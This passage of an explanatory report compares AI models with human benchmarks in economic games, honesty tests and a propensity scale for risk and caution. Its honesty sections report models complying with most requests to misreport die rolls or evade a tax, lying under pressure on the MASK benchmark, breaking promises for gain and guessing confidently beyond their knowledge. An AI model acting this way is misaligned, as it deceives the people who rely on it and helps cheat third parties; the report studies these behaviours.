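| Ultimatum responder: lowest acceptable offer | $34.9 (20.3) | peaks at $1 and $50 | 39 | 43 |
| Trust investor: investment | $42.0 (36.1) | $46 (7) | 25 | 65 |
| Trust banker: return out of $150 | $59.4 (39.5) | $89 (12) | 53 | 28 |
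| Public goods: contribution out of $20 | $9.0 | $10.3 | 63 | 16 |
| Bomb risk: boxes opened | most common choice 50 | 57.6 (17.4) | 66 | 16 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: first-round cooperation | 45% | 92% | 4 | 50 |

ChatGPT-4 won 45.2 percent of contests on average across the eight roles, compared with 39.5 percent for a random person and 30.0 percent for ChatGPT-3. By this rule, ChatGPT-4 passed and ChatGPT-3 failed.

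ChatGPT-4 was also on the generous and cooperative side. Its z-score was 1.1 as dictator, 0.8 as banker, 0.3 as proposer and 0.1 as investor. Many people kept everything as dictator or banker, or contributed nothing to the public good, but neither chatbot ever did. These z-scores can't be reliably converted into percentiles with the normal curve, because the distribution of people's choices has several peaks. Human investors, for instance, tended to invest at one extreme or the other. ChatGPT-4 usually invested half, which is close to the human mean but not a typical human choice, so it lost most contests in that role.

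The dictator game results show that winning a contest is weak evidence of where a chatbot falls in the human distribution. ChatGPT-4 gave almost twice as much as the average person but still won more contests than a random person would, because many people choose an even split.

The same model's questionnaire answers, however, put its agreeableness at only the 32nd percentile among people. The game results also depended on the prompt. ChatGPT-3 gave $35 on average as dictator but $46 when asked to explain its choice, a change of half a human standard deviation.

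### Position and spread

A model's position is where its typical choice falls among people's choices. Its spread is how much its choices vary from run to run. ChatGPT-4's spread was zero in two roles and less than a third of the spread among people in two more.

How much a model's narrow spread matters depends on whether the model counts as one respondent or as a population, a question Sühr and colleagues raised about questionnaires. Mei and colleagues treat it as one respondent, so a narrow spread is harmless and makes its percentile more precise. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) also discusses the population reading, under which a narrow spread is a failure. Replacing survey respondents with a model requires a human spread of answers, whereas measuring an assistant's generosity requires its position in the human distribution. Even when a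 model counts as one respondent, its narrow spread may matter if millions of people delegate their decisions to it.

Later in 2024, the same group tested five newer models in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and added a second measure, the Wasserstein distance between each model's choices and people's. The models ranked differently on the two measures. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest win rate, 46.4 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet won only 36.3 percent, less than the human benchmark. Yet Claude's distribution of choices was closer to the human one, at a distance of 20.7, compared with 22.3 for Llama. Llama and Mistral Large 2 were much closer to each other, at 4.5, than either was to people.

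The spread was still too narrow in November 2026, when Saxena and colleagues repeated five of the games with eight current language models. The team compared these with decision models, a new kind of AI model that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text. The four leading decision models were significantly closer to the human distribution in 79 of 80 comparisons, but the language models were better at matching the most common human choice. Language models showed the same weakness in a hiring experiment, where they switched abruptly between a standard job and a flexible one as the pay gap changed, while people shifted gradually.

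Prompts can widen the spread of a model's choices. Jackson and colleagues gave a language model trait levels such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5" and combined different levels of three traits to match the distribution of human choices closely. But they selected the combinations that best fitted the human data, so the result, like other role-play, does not describe how an assistant behaves without assigned traits.

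### Newer models differ widely in cooperation

The finding that chatbots are more cooperative than people no longer holds in general. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37 percent for people who play the prisoner's dilemma once.

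A model's percentile is of little use for predicting its successor's, because the rate could rise or fall sharply between successive models from one developer. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

The models' strategies also differed in ways the averages don't show. Over ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people.

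These rates are hard to compare with human rates because they depend on the opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. After the first round, it would therefore cooperate about 75 percent of the time with opponents who cooperate in 80 percent of rounds, and about 40 percent of the time with opponents who cooperate in 40 percent. The frontier models in the study faced only fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, while the smaller ones also played each other. That difference may explain part of the gap between Opus and Anthropic's smaller Haiku models, which cooperated about 40 percent of the time. It can't explain why GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 percent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

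### Post-training and human-like choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, looked for a general cause of such differences from people. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. A model reads a transcript up to the point where the participant responds, and the researchers record the probability it gives to what the person actually did. The score is the negative log-likelihood:

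NLL = −(1/N) Σ log P(human response)

Lower scores are better. Unlike the Turing test, this score penalizes a model for putting nearly all its probability on the most common answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that predicted the human shares of 55 and 45 percent would score 0.69, while one that gave defection a probability of 99 percent would score 2.08.

Post-trained models predicted people worse than the base models they came from in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But it grew with each Qwen generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. Adding a participant's age, nationality and other details to the prompt made almost no difference.

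Overconfidence is only part of the reason, because after post-training a model's top answer also matched people's responses less often. Sharpening the model's predictions would not have changed its top answer. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) proposes that human raters reward cooperative and fair answers, so models learn to predict behaviour that people approve of instead of what people actually do. ChatGPT-4's even splits fit that explanation, but GPT-5 Nano's constant defection does not.

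Post-training does not always have this effect. After further training on human responses from such experiments, the model Centaur predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better on tasks it had not seen. All these figures measure how well models predict people, not what the models themselves would choose.

### Familiar games

Economists have published thousands of pages on these games, so a model may have learned both the theory and the usual results. A model that offers half because it learned that people do would score well, but it might choose differently in an unfamiliar situation.

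*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this by changing the payoffs. In one version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. A player who wants the most points should therefore reject any offer below 40, whereas people in the ordinary game reject offers below roughly a third of the 100 points. Of 12 open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, only one set its threshold correctly. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the published human pattern better than the new rules. Memory does not explain every failure, since Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40, which fits neither the human pattern nor the new payoffs.

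The only model that passed was also the only one trained to reason, and Bin Tareaf had switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode. Larger reasoning models might well pass.

The same study suggests that one-shot games overstate how closely models match people. In the public goods game, eight of 11 models matched people's average first contribution of about half the endowment. People then contribute less and less, but seven of the models had increased their contributions by the tenth round, and none matched the human level at the end. Response bias also affected some choices. Listing the two actions in the opposite order changed Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points.

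### Choices without stakes

Mei and colleagues could not pay the chatbots, so they asked how the chatbots would divide imaginary money. A person who gives away $50 has $50 less to spend, but a chatbot has no use for money, so even with real payment its gift would involve no sacrifice. Its answer is closer to a statement about what is fair than to the costly choice that economists try to observe in people.

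When a model acts for someone else, such as in a negotiation, the stakes are real and its generosity could cost that person money. Playing against random human partners, ChatGPT-4 would have earned less than the average person as dictator ($50 versus $74), as banker ($61 versus $91), and in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma ($205 versus $345). It would have earned more only in the ultimatum game. These games do not test whether a model that gives away imaginary money would do the same with a client's money.

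### Players on a teaching platform

The human players were mostly college and high school students. The data cover 59 countries, but 57 percent of the sessions took place in the United States. Students who play in an economics class may also have just learned which choice the theory recommends, and this could make them look more selfish than other people.

The MobLab players' averages are similar to those in reviews that combine many experiments. In the review results Bin Tareaf lists, people give away 28 percent of the money as dictators, offer 40 percent as proposers, invest 50 percent and return 37 percent. The MobLab players gave 26 percent, offered 44, invested 42 and returned 40. ChatGPT-4's gift of half is well above both dictator figures, so its position on the generous side does not depend on using students as the comparison group. However, groups with similar averages can have different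 numbers of people at the extremes, which could change a high percentile.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) has since turned 12,685 observations from the platform into a benchmark, so newer models can also be compared with the same players.

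## Honesty: cheating tasks and dishonest requests

None of those games lets a player gain by lying. Researchers study honesty with other tasks, but these measure different kinds of honesty. Someone who never lies for money may still help a friend pad an expense claim, and someone who would refuse to do either may bluff when they don't know an answer. Anyone who claims that a model is "more honest than 80 percent of people" therefore has to specify which kind of honesty they mean. They also need a score on the same test for each person in the norm group, because percentiles are calculated from individual scores.

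| Meaning of honesty | How researchers test it | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Not lying for gain | Paid reports of a private die roll or coin flip | Tens of thousands of people, mostly as group averages |
| Refusing to help others cheat | Requests to cheat on someone else's behalf | Two US samples, as rates of compliance |
| Stating what one believes | Comparing statements made under pressure with beliefs | None on the test given to models |
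| Admitting ignorance | Hard questions with the option of not answering | None on the test given to models |

Questionnaires measure a fifth thing, which is whether respondents describe themselves as honest. Individual human norms are easy to find for that one.

### A die roll that nobody else sees

In the die-roll task, which Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced in 2013, participants roll a die in private and report the number. The experimenter pays them more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether any one report is true. But if a large group reported honestly, each number would come up about one time in six, so an excess of high numbers shows that some people lied.

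Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies that used this task or a coin-flip version of it, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They put all the results on a common scale, which for a six-sided die is

r = (mean report − 3.5) / 2.5

An honest group would average 0, and a group that always reported 6 would average 1. The actual average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues found no change in behaviour as the possible gain rose from a few cents to 50 dollars, and no country averaged much above 0.5.

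An average of 0.234 does not show how many people lied. If 23.4 percent of participants always reported 6 and the rest told the truth, the group would score 0.234. It would score almost the same if 70 percent added one to every roll below 6. The distribution of reports can distinguish these cases, since 6 would make up 36 percent of reports in the first and 28 percent in the second. Neither matches the data exactly, because people in almost every die-roll experiment reported 5 more often than one time in six, so some liars reported less than the maximum.

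The distribution still doesn't show who lied. Even in the first case, a person who reports a 6 has a 46 percent chance of having rolled one. A tester could run a model many times and compare its average with the averages of human groups, but this would not give the model's percentile among individual people. A model that scored 0 would be more honest than the typical group, although most members of that group might be just as honest.

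Repeated reports provide more information about individuals. In experiments with many coin flips, fewer than 1 participant in 20 always claimed the winning side. Luck is still a problem when there are few reports. Over ten honest die rolls, a person's score has a standard deviation of 0.683/√10, or 0.22, which is nearly as large as the average effect of lying. Over 60 rolls, it falls to 0.09.

*The Truth About Lies*, a meta-analysis by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combines 565 experiments, including some with games in which one player can mislead another. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, counts 163 results from coin flips and 129 from die rolls in the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis adds to the evidence on groups, but scoring an individual's honesty still requires repeated reports or reports that can be checked.

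A language model can't take the original test because it has no die to roll in private. Asking it to think of a number doesn't help, because it may never have one in mind, as noted by the blogger wyclif, who offered ChatGPT money to misreport such a number. The model rereads the conversation at each turn and continues as if it had chosen a number, so a false report may be closer to invention than to lying. Testers can avoid this problem by putting the roll in the prompt, which also lets them check every report.

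Researchers can also score individual people's honesty when they can check each report. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed participants ten die rolls on a screen and paid them one to six cents per report. About 95 percent of the 357 people who reported for themselves were honest all ten times. If ties count half, a perfectly honest model would be at about the 53rd percentile. A model could therefore rank as less honest than nearly everyone on this version of the task, but no model could rank far above average.

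The human figure also depends on how people do the task. Other participants had a simple program report for them. About 75 percent stayed honest when they had to write a rule for each number, and about 50 percent did when they chose the data that trained the program. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. Compared with that last group, the perfectly honest model would be at about the 93rd percentile.

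### Identical requests to cheat, for people and models

Köbis and colleagues then compared human and AI agents directly. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls for them. Another 975 people each carried out four of these instructions as agents, and GPT-4 carried out every instruction five times. Neither kind of agent was told whether the writer had a person or a machine in mind. For one randomly chosen instruction, human agents earned five cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money.

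Human agents and GPT-4 both followed more than 96 percent of the honest instructions. Human agents complied with 42 percent of the requests to cheat fully by reporting a 6 every time, and GPT-4 complied with 93 percent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a second experiment, agents declared someone's earnings, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. Human agents complied with 26 percent of the requests to cheat fully by declaring nothing, and GPT-4 complied with 61 percent.

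The payments can't explain the gap, since they gave people, but not GPT-4, a reason to comply. Köbis and colleagues attribute it to the moral costs that people, unlike machines, bear when they cheat for someone else. The results also fit a simpler description, that GPT-4 followed nearly all the die-roll instructions, honest or dishonest. The experiment therefore shows how rarely GPT-4 refused, but not whether it would cheat without being asked.

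These data allow only a coarse percentile. For a single request to cheat on the die roll, an agent that complies is at the 21st percentile for honesty and one that does not is at the 71st, again counting ties as half. Finer distinctions would require many dishonest requests per person, but about one instruction in seven asked for full cheating. If the researchers assigned instructions at random, about nine in ten human agents received at most one such request.

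The researchers repeated the die-roll test with four models, using 55 requests for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 percent and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. They then added one of three safeguards, either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message:

- a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity
- a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest
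- a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls

GPT-4 mostly stopped complying under all six combinations. The other three models mostly kept complying, except when the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. A prohibition there multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.008, which would take a model from 98 percent compliance to about 28 percent. It also worked best in the tax experiment, where the task-specific reminder in the system prompt had no significant effect. How a model compares with people can therefore depend on a single sentence and where the tester puts it. The human agents did not get these reminders, so the human figures apply only to the version without safeguards.

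Apart from this study, there is little direct evidence on cheating by models and people, and newer models have since replaced all four that it tested. Later models are not always stricter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model cooperates with human misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. That assessment gives no human rate for comparison.

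*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) comes closer to measuring lying for one's own gain. In its games, groups of three to five agents publicly announce what they will do, and each then chooses what to do. Frontier models easily broke their promises when doing so improved their own outcome. The study separates lies that benefit the liar at the group's expense from lies that leave the group no worse off, a useful distinction that die-roll results can't show. But the models are prompted to maximise their outcome, so a model that breaks a promise may be following instructions. Its lying rate can't be compared with that of people in a die-roll task who received no such instruction.

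### Honesty-Humility scores

The HEXACO personality inventory adds a sixth trait, Honesty-Humility, to a modified version of the Big Five. *Measure what Matters* (2025) gives an example item, which states that the respondent would never accept a bribe, however large. The trait also covers modesty and a lack of greed, so it is broader than truthfulness.

Two studies reported models' scores alongside those of a human sample. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) used the 60-item version, and *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023), later extended to newer models, used the 100-item version. The z-scores and percentiles below are calculated from their figures and assume a normal distribution.

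| Model | Items | People: mean (SD) | Model's mean | z | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60 | 3.58 (0.65) | 3.60 | 0.03 | 51 |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 3.58 (0.65) | 4.63 | 1.62 | 95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 3.58 (0.65) | 4.46 | 1.35 | 91 |
| GPT-3 | 100 | 3.30 (0.74) | 4.91 | 2.18 | 99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 3.30 (0.74) | 3.91 | 0.82 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 3.30 (0.74) | 3.85 | 0.74 | 77 |
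| GPT-4o | 100 | 3.30 (0.74) | 4.54 | 1.68 | 95 |
| Gemini | 100 | 3.30 (0.74) | 4.16 | 1.16 | 88 |
| Llama 3 | 100 | 3.30 (0.74) | 4.57 | 1.72 | 96 |
| Mixtral | 100 | 3.30 (0.74) | 4.47 | 1.58 | 94 |

GPT-4 appears twice in the table, at the 95th and 77th percentiles. *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) found scores of 4.69, 4.30 and 4.50 at three temperature settings. Across the three studies, GPT-4's score varies by 0.84 points, which is more than one human standard deviation. All the models in the table are old, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

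*On the Psychology of GPT-4* calls the high scores surprising, because a model trained to predict text by ordinary people should describe itself as about average. It suggests that developers added the honesty and humility later to make the product more pleasant. GPT-3, the oldest model in the table, scored at the 99th percentile, which fits that explanation only if the version tested had already received some post-training.

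GPT-4 also shows how far self-description and behaviour can diverge. In one study it rated itself more honest and humble than about 95 percent of people, and in another it carried out 93 percent of the requests to cheat, more than twice the human rate. The studies may have used different versions of the model, and refusing to help a cheat is only part of what the scale covers. Even so, anyone who used the questionnaire to choose an honest agent would have been misled. (Kocielnik and colleagues did find some agreement between self-reported and measured honesty, but treated it as provisional.)

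*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) gives the HEXACO personality inventory to agents that play different people. As with other role-play, the results don't show where the model itself falls in the human distribution.

### Checking statements against a model's own beliefs

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 1,500 examples based on this distinction. Each example has a factual proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The prompt may, for instance, ask the model to write a misleading press statement or continue a draft that contains falsehoods.

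The researchers also ask the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. Another language model extracts the claim that the tested model made under pressure. If that claim differs from the belief, the answer counts as a lie. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4 percent and says so under pressure is inaccurate but honest. In a sample of 150 examples, the automatic verdicts agreed with human labels 86.4 percent of the time.

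When honesty and accuracy were measured separately across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In early 2025, lying rates among the best-known models ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2.

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief count in its favour, and a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. In Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard based on 500 private examples, these two categories together make up about 25 to 35 percent of responses. If the figure is 30 percent, a model with a score of 49 percent lies in 73 percent (51/70) of the cases where it has a consistent belief and makes a clear claim.

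On the leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.3, while DeepSeek V3 (the March 2025 version) scored 44.5. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.3 to 82.1. Among later models, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3 for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's September 2026 card, however, describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often goes along with system prompts that ask for false claims it considers fairly harmless.

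Without a human sample, a score of 95 can't show that a model is more honest than most people. Many employees would write a misleading press release if their manager asked, but nobody knows how many would do so in response to these prompts. Giving people the whole test would distort the comparison, because most people have no firm belief about many of the facts and the scoring rule would reward them for it. Researchers would do better to start with the 27 percent of the leaderboard's examples that state the relevant facts in the prompt. They could give people the same facts and pressure, then count the lies told by people and models.

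### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model can also mislead without contradicting any belief, by giving a confident answer when it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured this with 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics. (They are a different team from the Jackson and colleagues who modelled economic games.) The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident and say that no answer is better than a wrong one. The test's hallucination rate is

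i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined to answer. Correct answers don't enter the formula, so the rate describes only what the model does when it fails to get a question right.

A model that knows more answers can still guess more often when it doesn't know one. In the original results, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it gave wrong answers to about 49 percent of all questions (0.61 × 0.81). Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 percent correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26 percent, so it gave wrong answers to about 22 percent of all questions.

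Models with equal knowledge can also differ in how often they guess. Grok 4 answered the same share of questions correctly as GPT-5, but had a hallucination rate of 64 percent. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 card that, when asked factual questions it must answer from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

A high rate is not always a failure of honesty. If a model is confident in a false answer, it states what it believes and would pass MASK on that question. The hallucination rate combines such errors with guesses that the model had reason to doubt. Asking for a confidence rating with each answer would help to separate the two. (The next section treats answering beyond one's knowledge as a propensity with its own scale.)

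Human answers would be easy to collect but hard to compare with a model's, because the formula calculates each respondent's rate only over the questions that respondent did not answer correctly. A typical adult would fail nearly all 6,000 questions and have no idea about most of them, so declining would be easy. A model that knows 40 percent of the answers probably has partial knowledge of many of the others, and it is more likely to guess on those. A fairer comparison would give each respondent, human or model, a set of questions they can answer about half of.

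## Caution: a latent-trait scale that has no human norms yet

An assistant can be too cautious or too careless. It is dangerous if it deletes files without checking, and it gets little done if it asks for confirmation before every step. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. These options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is the best way to make money. A very cautious respondent takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, and both make less on average than they would with the second option.

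The S-shaped curve of ordinary item response theory only rises. That suits abilities, since knowing more arithmetic never makes anyone worse at sums, but it can't describe dispositions that a respondent can have too little or too much of. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who call dispositions propensities, replace the curve's single difficulty value with a lower and an upper limit. A respondent is likely to succeed on an item if their propensity falls between its limits, a range called the ideal band. The idea draws on the ideal-point models that psychologists use for attitude statements, which people may reject as either too mild or too extreme.

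Bands differ in width. Suppose a system that likes red has to choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, so the band is narrow. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference for red leads to the wrong choice, so the band is wider. For a question such as 15 × 4, colour preference makes no difference, so the band has no limits. One number per item is not enough, because a band that allows only perfect neutrality and a band without limits both have their midpoint at 0.

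### The two-sided curve

The probability of success on an item is

P = A × σ(a′(θ − L)) × σ(a′(U − θ))

with r = (U − L)/2, a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)²

Here θ is the respondent's level of the propensity, L and U are the limits of the band, r is half its width, and a sets how steeply the curve falls at the edges. On the risk-aversion scale, a respondent with a negative θ seeks risk and one with a positive θ avoids it. The first σ term is small for a respondent below the band, and the second is small for one above it. If U is infinite, the second term equals 1 and the formula becomes the two-parameter logistic model.

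Without the adjustments a′ and A, the product of the two terms would give a respondent in the middle of the band [0, 1] only a 39 percent chance of success when a is 1. The adjusted steepness a′ makes narrow bands sharper, and A raises the peak to 1. With both adjustments, the probability at either limit of the band is close to one half, between 0.50 and 0.57 when a is 1.

For the question about $10, $30 and $500, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, this gives r = 2, a′ = 1.65 and A = 1.08.

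| θ | Position | Probability of choosing the $30 gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −2.79 | Just inside the lower limit | 0.63 |
| −1 | Middle of the band | 1.00 |
| 0 | Neutral towards risk | 0.90 |
| 1 | Upper limit | 0.54 |
| 3 | Extremely cautious | 0.04 |

The third row shows a weakness of the formula. A neutral respondent should take the best gamble every time, but the curve always peaks in the middle of the band, and here the middle is on the risk-seeking side.

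To estimate a respondent's θ, researchers look for the value that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. They maximise

ℓ(θ) = Σ [y log P(θ) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(θ))]

where the sum runs over the items and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers the question above correctly but fails a second one, which offers a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2 percent chance of $515. The second question's band is [−1, 3].

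| θ | P, first question | P, second question | Probability of right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Of these three values, −2 fits the answers best, so the model looks risk-seeking. The calculation uses only whether each answer was right, not which wrong option the model chose, even though choosing the $10 or the $500 would directly show the direction of the bias.

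A respondent that makes no mistakes is hard to place on the scale because its score depends on the mix of questions. If half the questions have the band [−3, 1] and half have [−1, 3], the formula places it at 0. If three quarters have the band [−3, 1], the formula places it at about −0.35, slightly towards risk-seeking, although its answers show no bias.

### Limits set by a rubric

Ordinary item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from the answers of the people who took the test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead had a language model read each question and set its limits from a written rubric. They took this method from ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) to measure abilities.

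ADeLe has 18 rubrics, covering areas such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions per level. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, on questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for natural sciences. Adding hard questions to the test would lower its average mark but barely change that score, and the release of a better model would not change it either. This is an advantage over norms based on other AI systems, which go out of date within months.

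Five of the researchers also rated samples of the questions. Their agreement before discussing the ratings averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final consensus was 0.86. So the researchers and GPT-4o interpreted the rubrics similarly. But they were rating how demanding the questions were, and those ratings don't measure how a population would answer them.

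The propensity rubrics run from −3 to 3. Starting at 0, GPT-4.1 judged level by level whether a respondent with that much bias would still choose the unbiased option more than half of the time. The last "yes" in each direction became the limit. This causes a problem at the ends of the scale. In the second question above, no amount of caution should make anyone turn down the guaranteed $500, but the upper limit is 3 because the scale stops there. If the calculation treats 3 as a real limit, an extremely cautious respondent at θ = 3 has only a 54 percent chance of taking the money.

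### Twelve models on four propensities

In a paper posted in February 2026 and later revised, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured risk aversion, introversion versus extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. The paper gives about 250 questions for each in the main text but 348 to 359 in an appendix. The questions were deliberately easy, so that a wrong answer would more likely come from bias than from lack of ability.

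The researchers tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and o1, all now well behind the leading models. Each model answered without a system prompt and under seven prompts that specified a level from −3 to 3. The table shows the results for risk aversion. The fit is a pseudo-R², which is 1 if θ perfectly explains which questions the model got right and 0 if θ does no better than assuming the same chance of success on every question. Steerability is the correlation between the level in the prompt and the measured θ.

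| Model | θ without a prompt (standard error) | Fit | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −2.79 (0.18) | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | −1.34 (0.02) | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| o1 | −1.34 (0.02) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| Ministral 3 14B | −0.23 (0.12) | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.20 (0.14) | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 14B | −0.05 (0.18) | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.11 (0.16) | 0.01 | 0.92 |
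| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 (0.13) | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.83 (0.10) | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 32B | 0.85 (0.12) | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 70B | 0.95 (0.15) | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 1.10 (0.10) | 0.07 | 0.95 |

The fit is 0.12 or less for every model except Llama 3.2, so the estimates are weak evidence that GPT-4o and o1 seek risk or that the DeepSeek models are mildly cautious. Either the models with low fit made few mistakes, or their mistakes had little to do with the bands. GPT-4o's estimate is especially doubtful because its fit is negative and o1 has exactly the same estimate, standard error and fit, as do both models under the prompt that calls for neutrality. This suggests that the estimate comes from the set of questions or the fitting procedure, and that its small standard error means very little.

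Llama 3.2's score of −2.79 has a much better fit, but it depends heavily on the prompt. θ rose to 1.33 when the system prompt called for "no systematic preference for risk or certainty", and was −0.27 when it called for an absolute preference for the biggest possible win, far less extreme than with no prompt. A small model may also have misjudged some of the gambles, and those errors would register as a taste for risk.

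Steerability was 0.90 or higher in most cases, which shows that θ responds when a model's choices change. This is weaker evidence that θ measures a disposition, because the prompts nearly gave the models the answers. The prompt for level 2 of risk aversion told the model to prefer the safe option unless, for example, the risky one was worth more than twice as much on average. A model can apply such a rule by following instructions and doing some arithmetic, much as it could role-play in the personality experiments by following instructions. Some models were harder to steer. Nemotron's steerability on introversion was only 0.12, and Llama 3.2 stayed slightly on the prudent side of the ultracrepidarianism scale even when told to answer far beyond its knowledge.

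Without a prompt, all twelve models scored between −0.71 and 0.64 on ultracrepidarianism, within one level of neutral. These scores can't be compared with the hallucination rates in the previous section, because the questions here usually describe a situation and offer "admit that you don't know" as an option. A model may choose that option from a list and still guess when someone asks it for a fact.

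### Predicting success on other benchmarks

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They trained one classifier on ADeLe's 18 ability ratings for each question and another on the same ratings plus the question's propensity bands. They compared the two by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

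The study began with 360 reading questions, half of which could not be answered from the accompanying text. A model that tends to answer anyway should fail on that half. Adding the band for this tendency, called ultracrepidarianism, raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69.

They also used six existing benchmarks not designed to test propensities, including the LSAT, the SAT and a civil service examination. When the classifier had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the bands added only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When it predicted results on a benchmark it had never seen, the bands added 0.019, and ten of the twelve models showed a gain. Replacing each band with its midpoint lowered the classifier's performance on the unseen benchmarks by 0.007 to 0.008, so the width of the band seems to carry some information.

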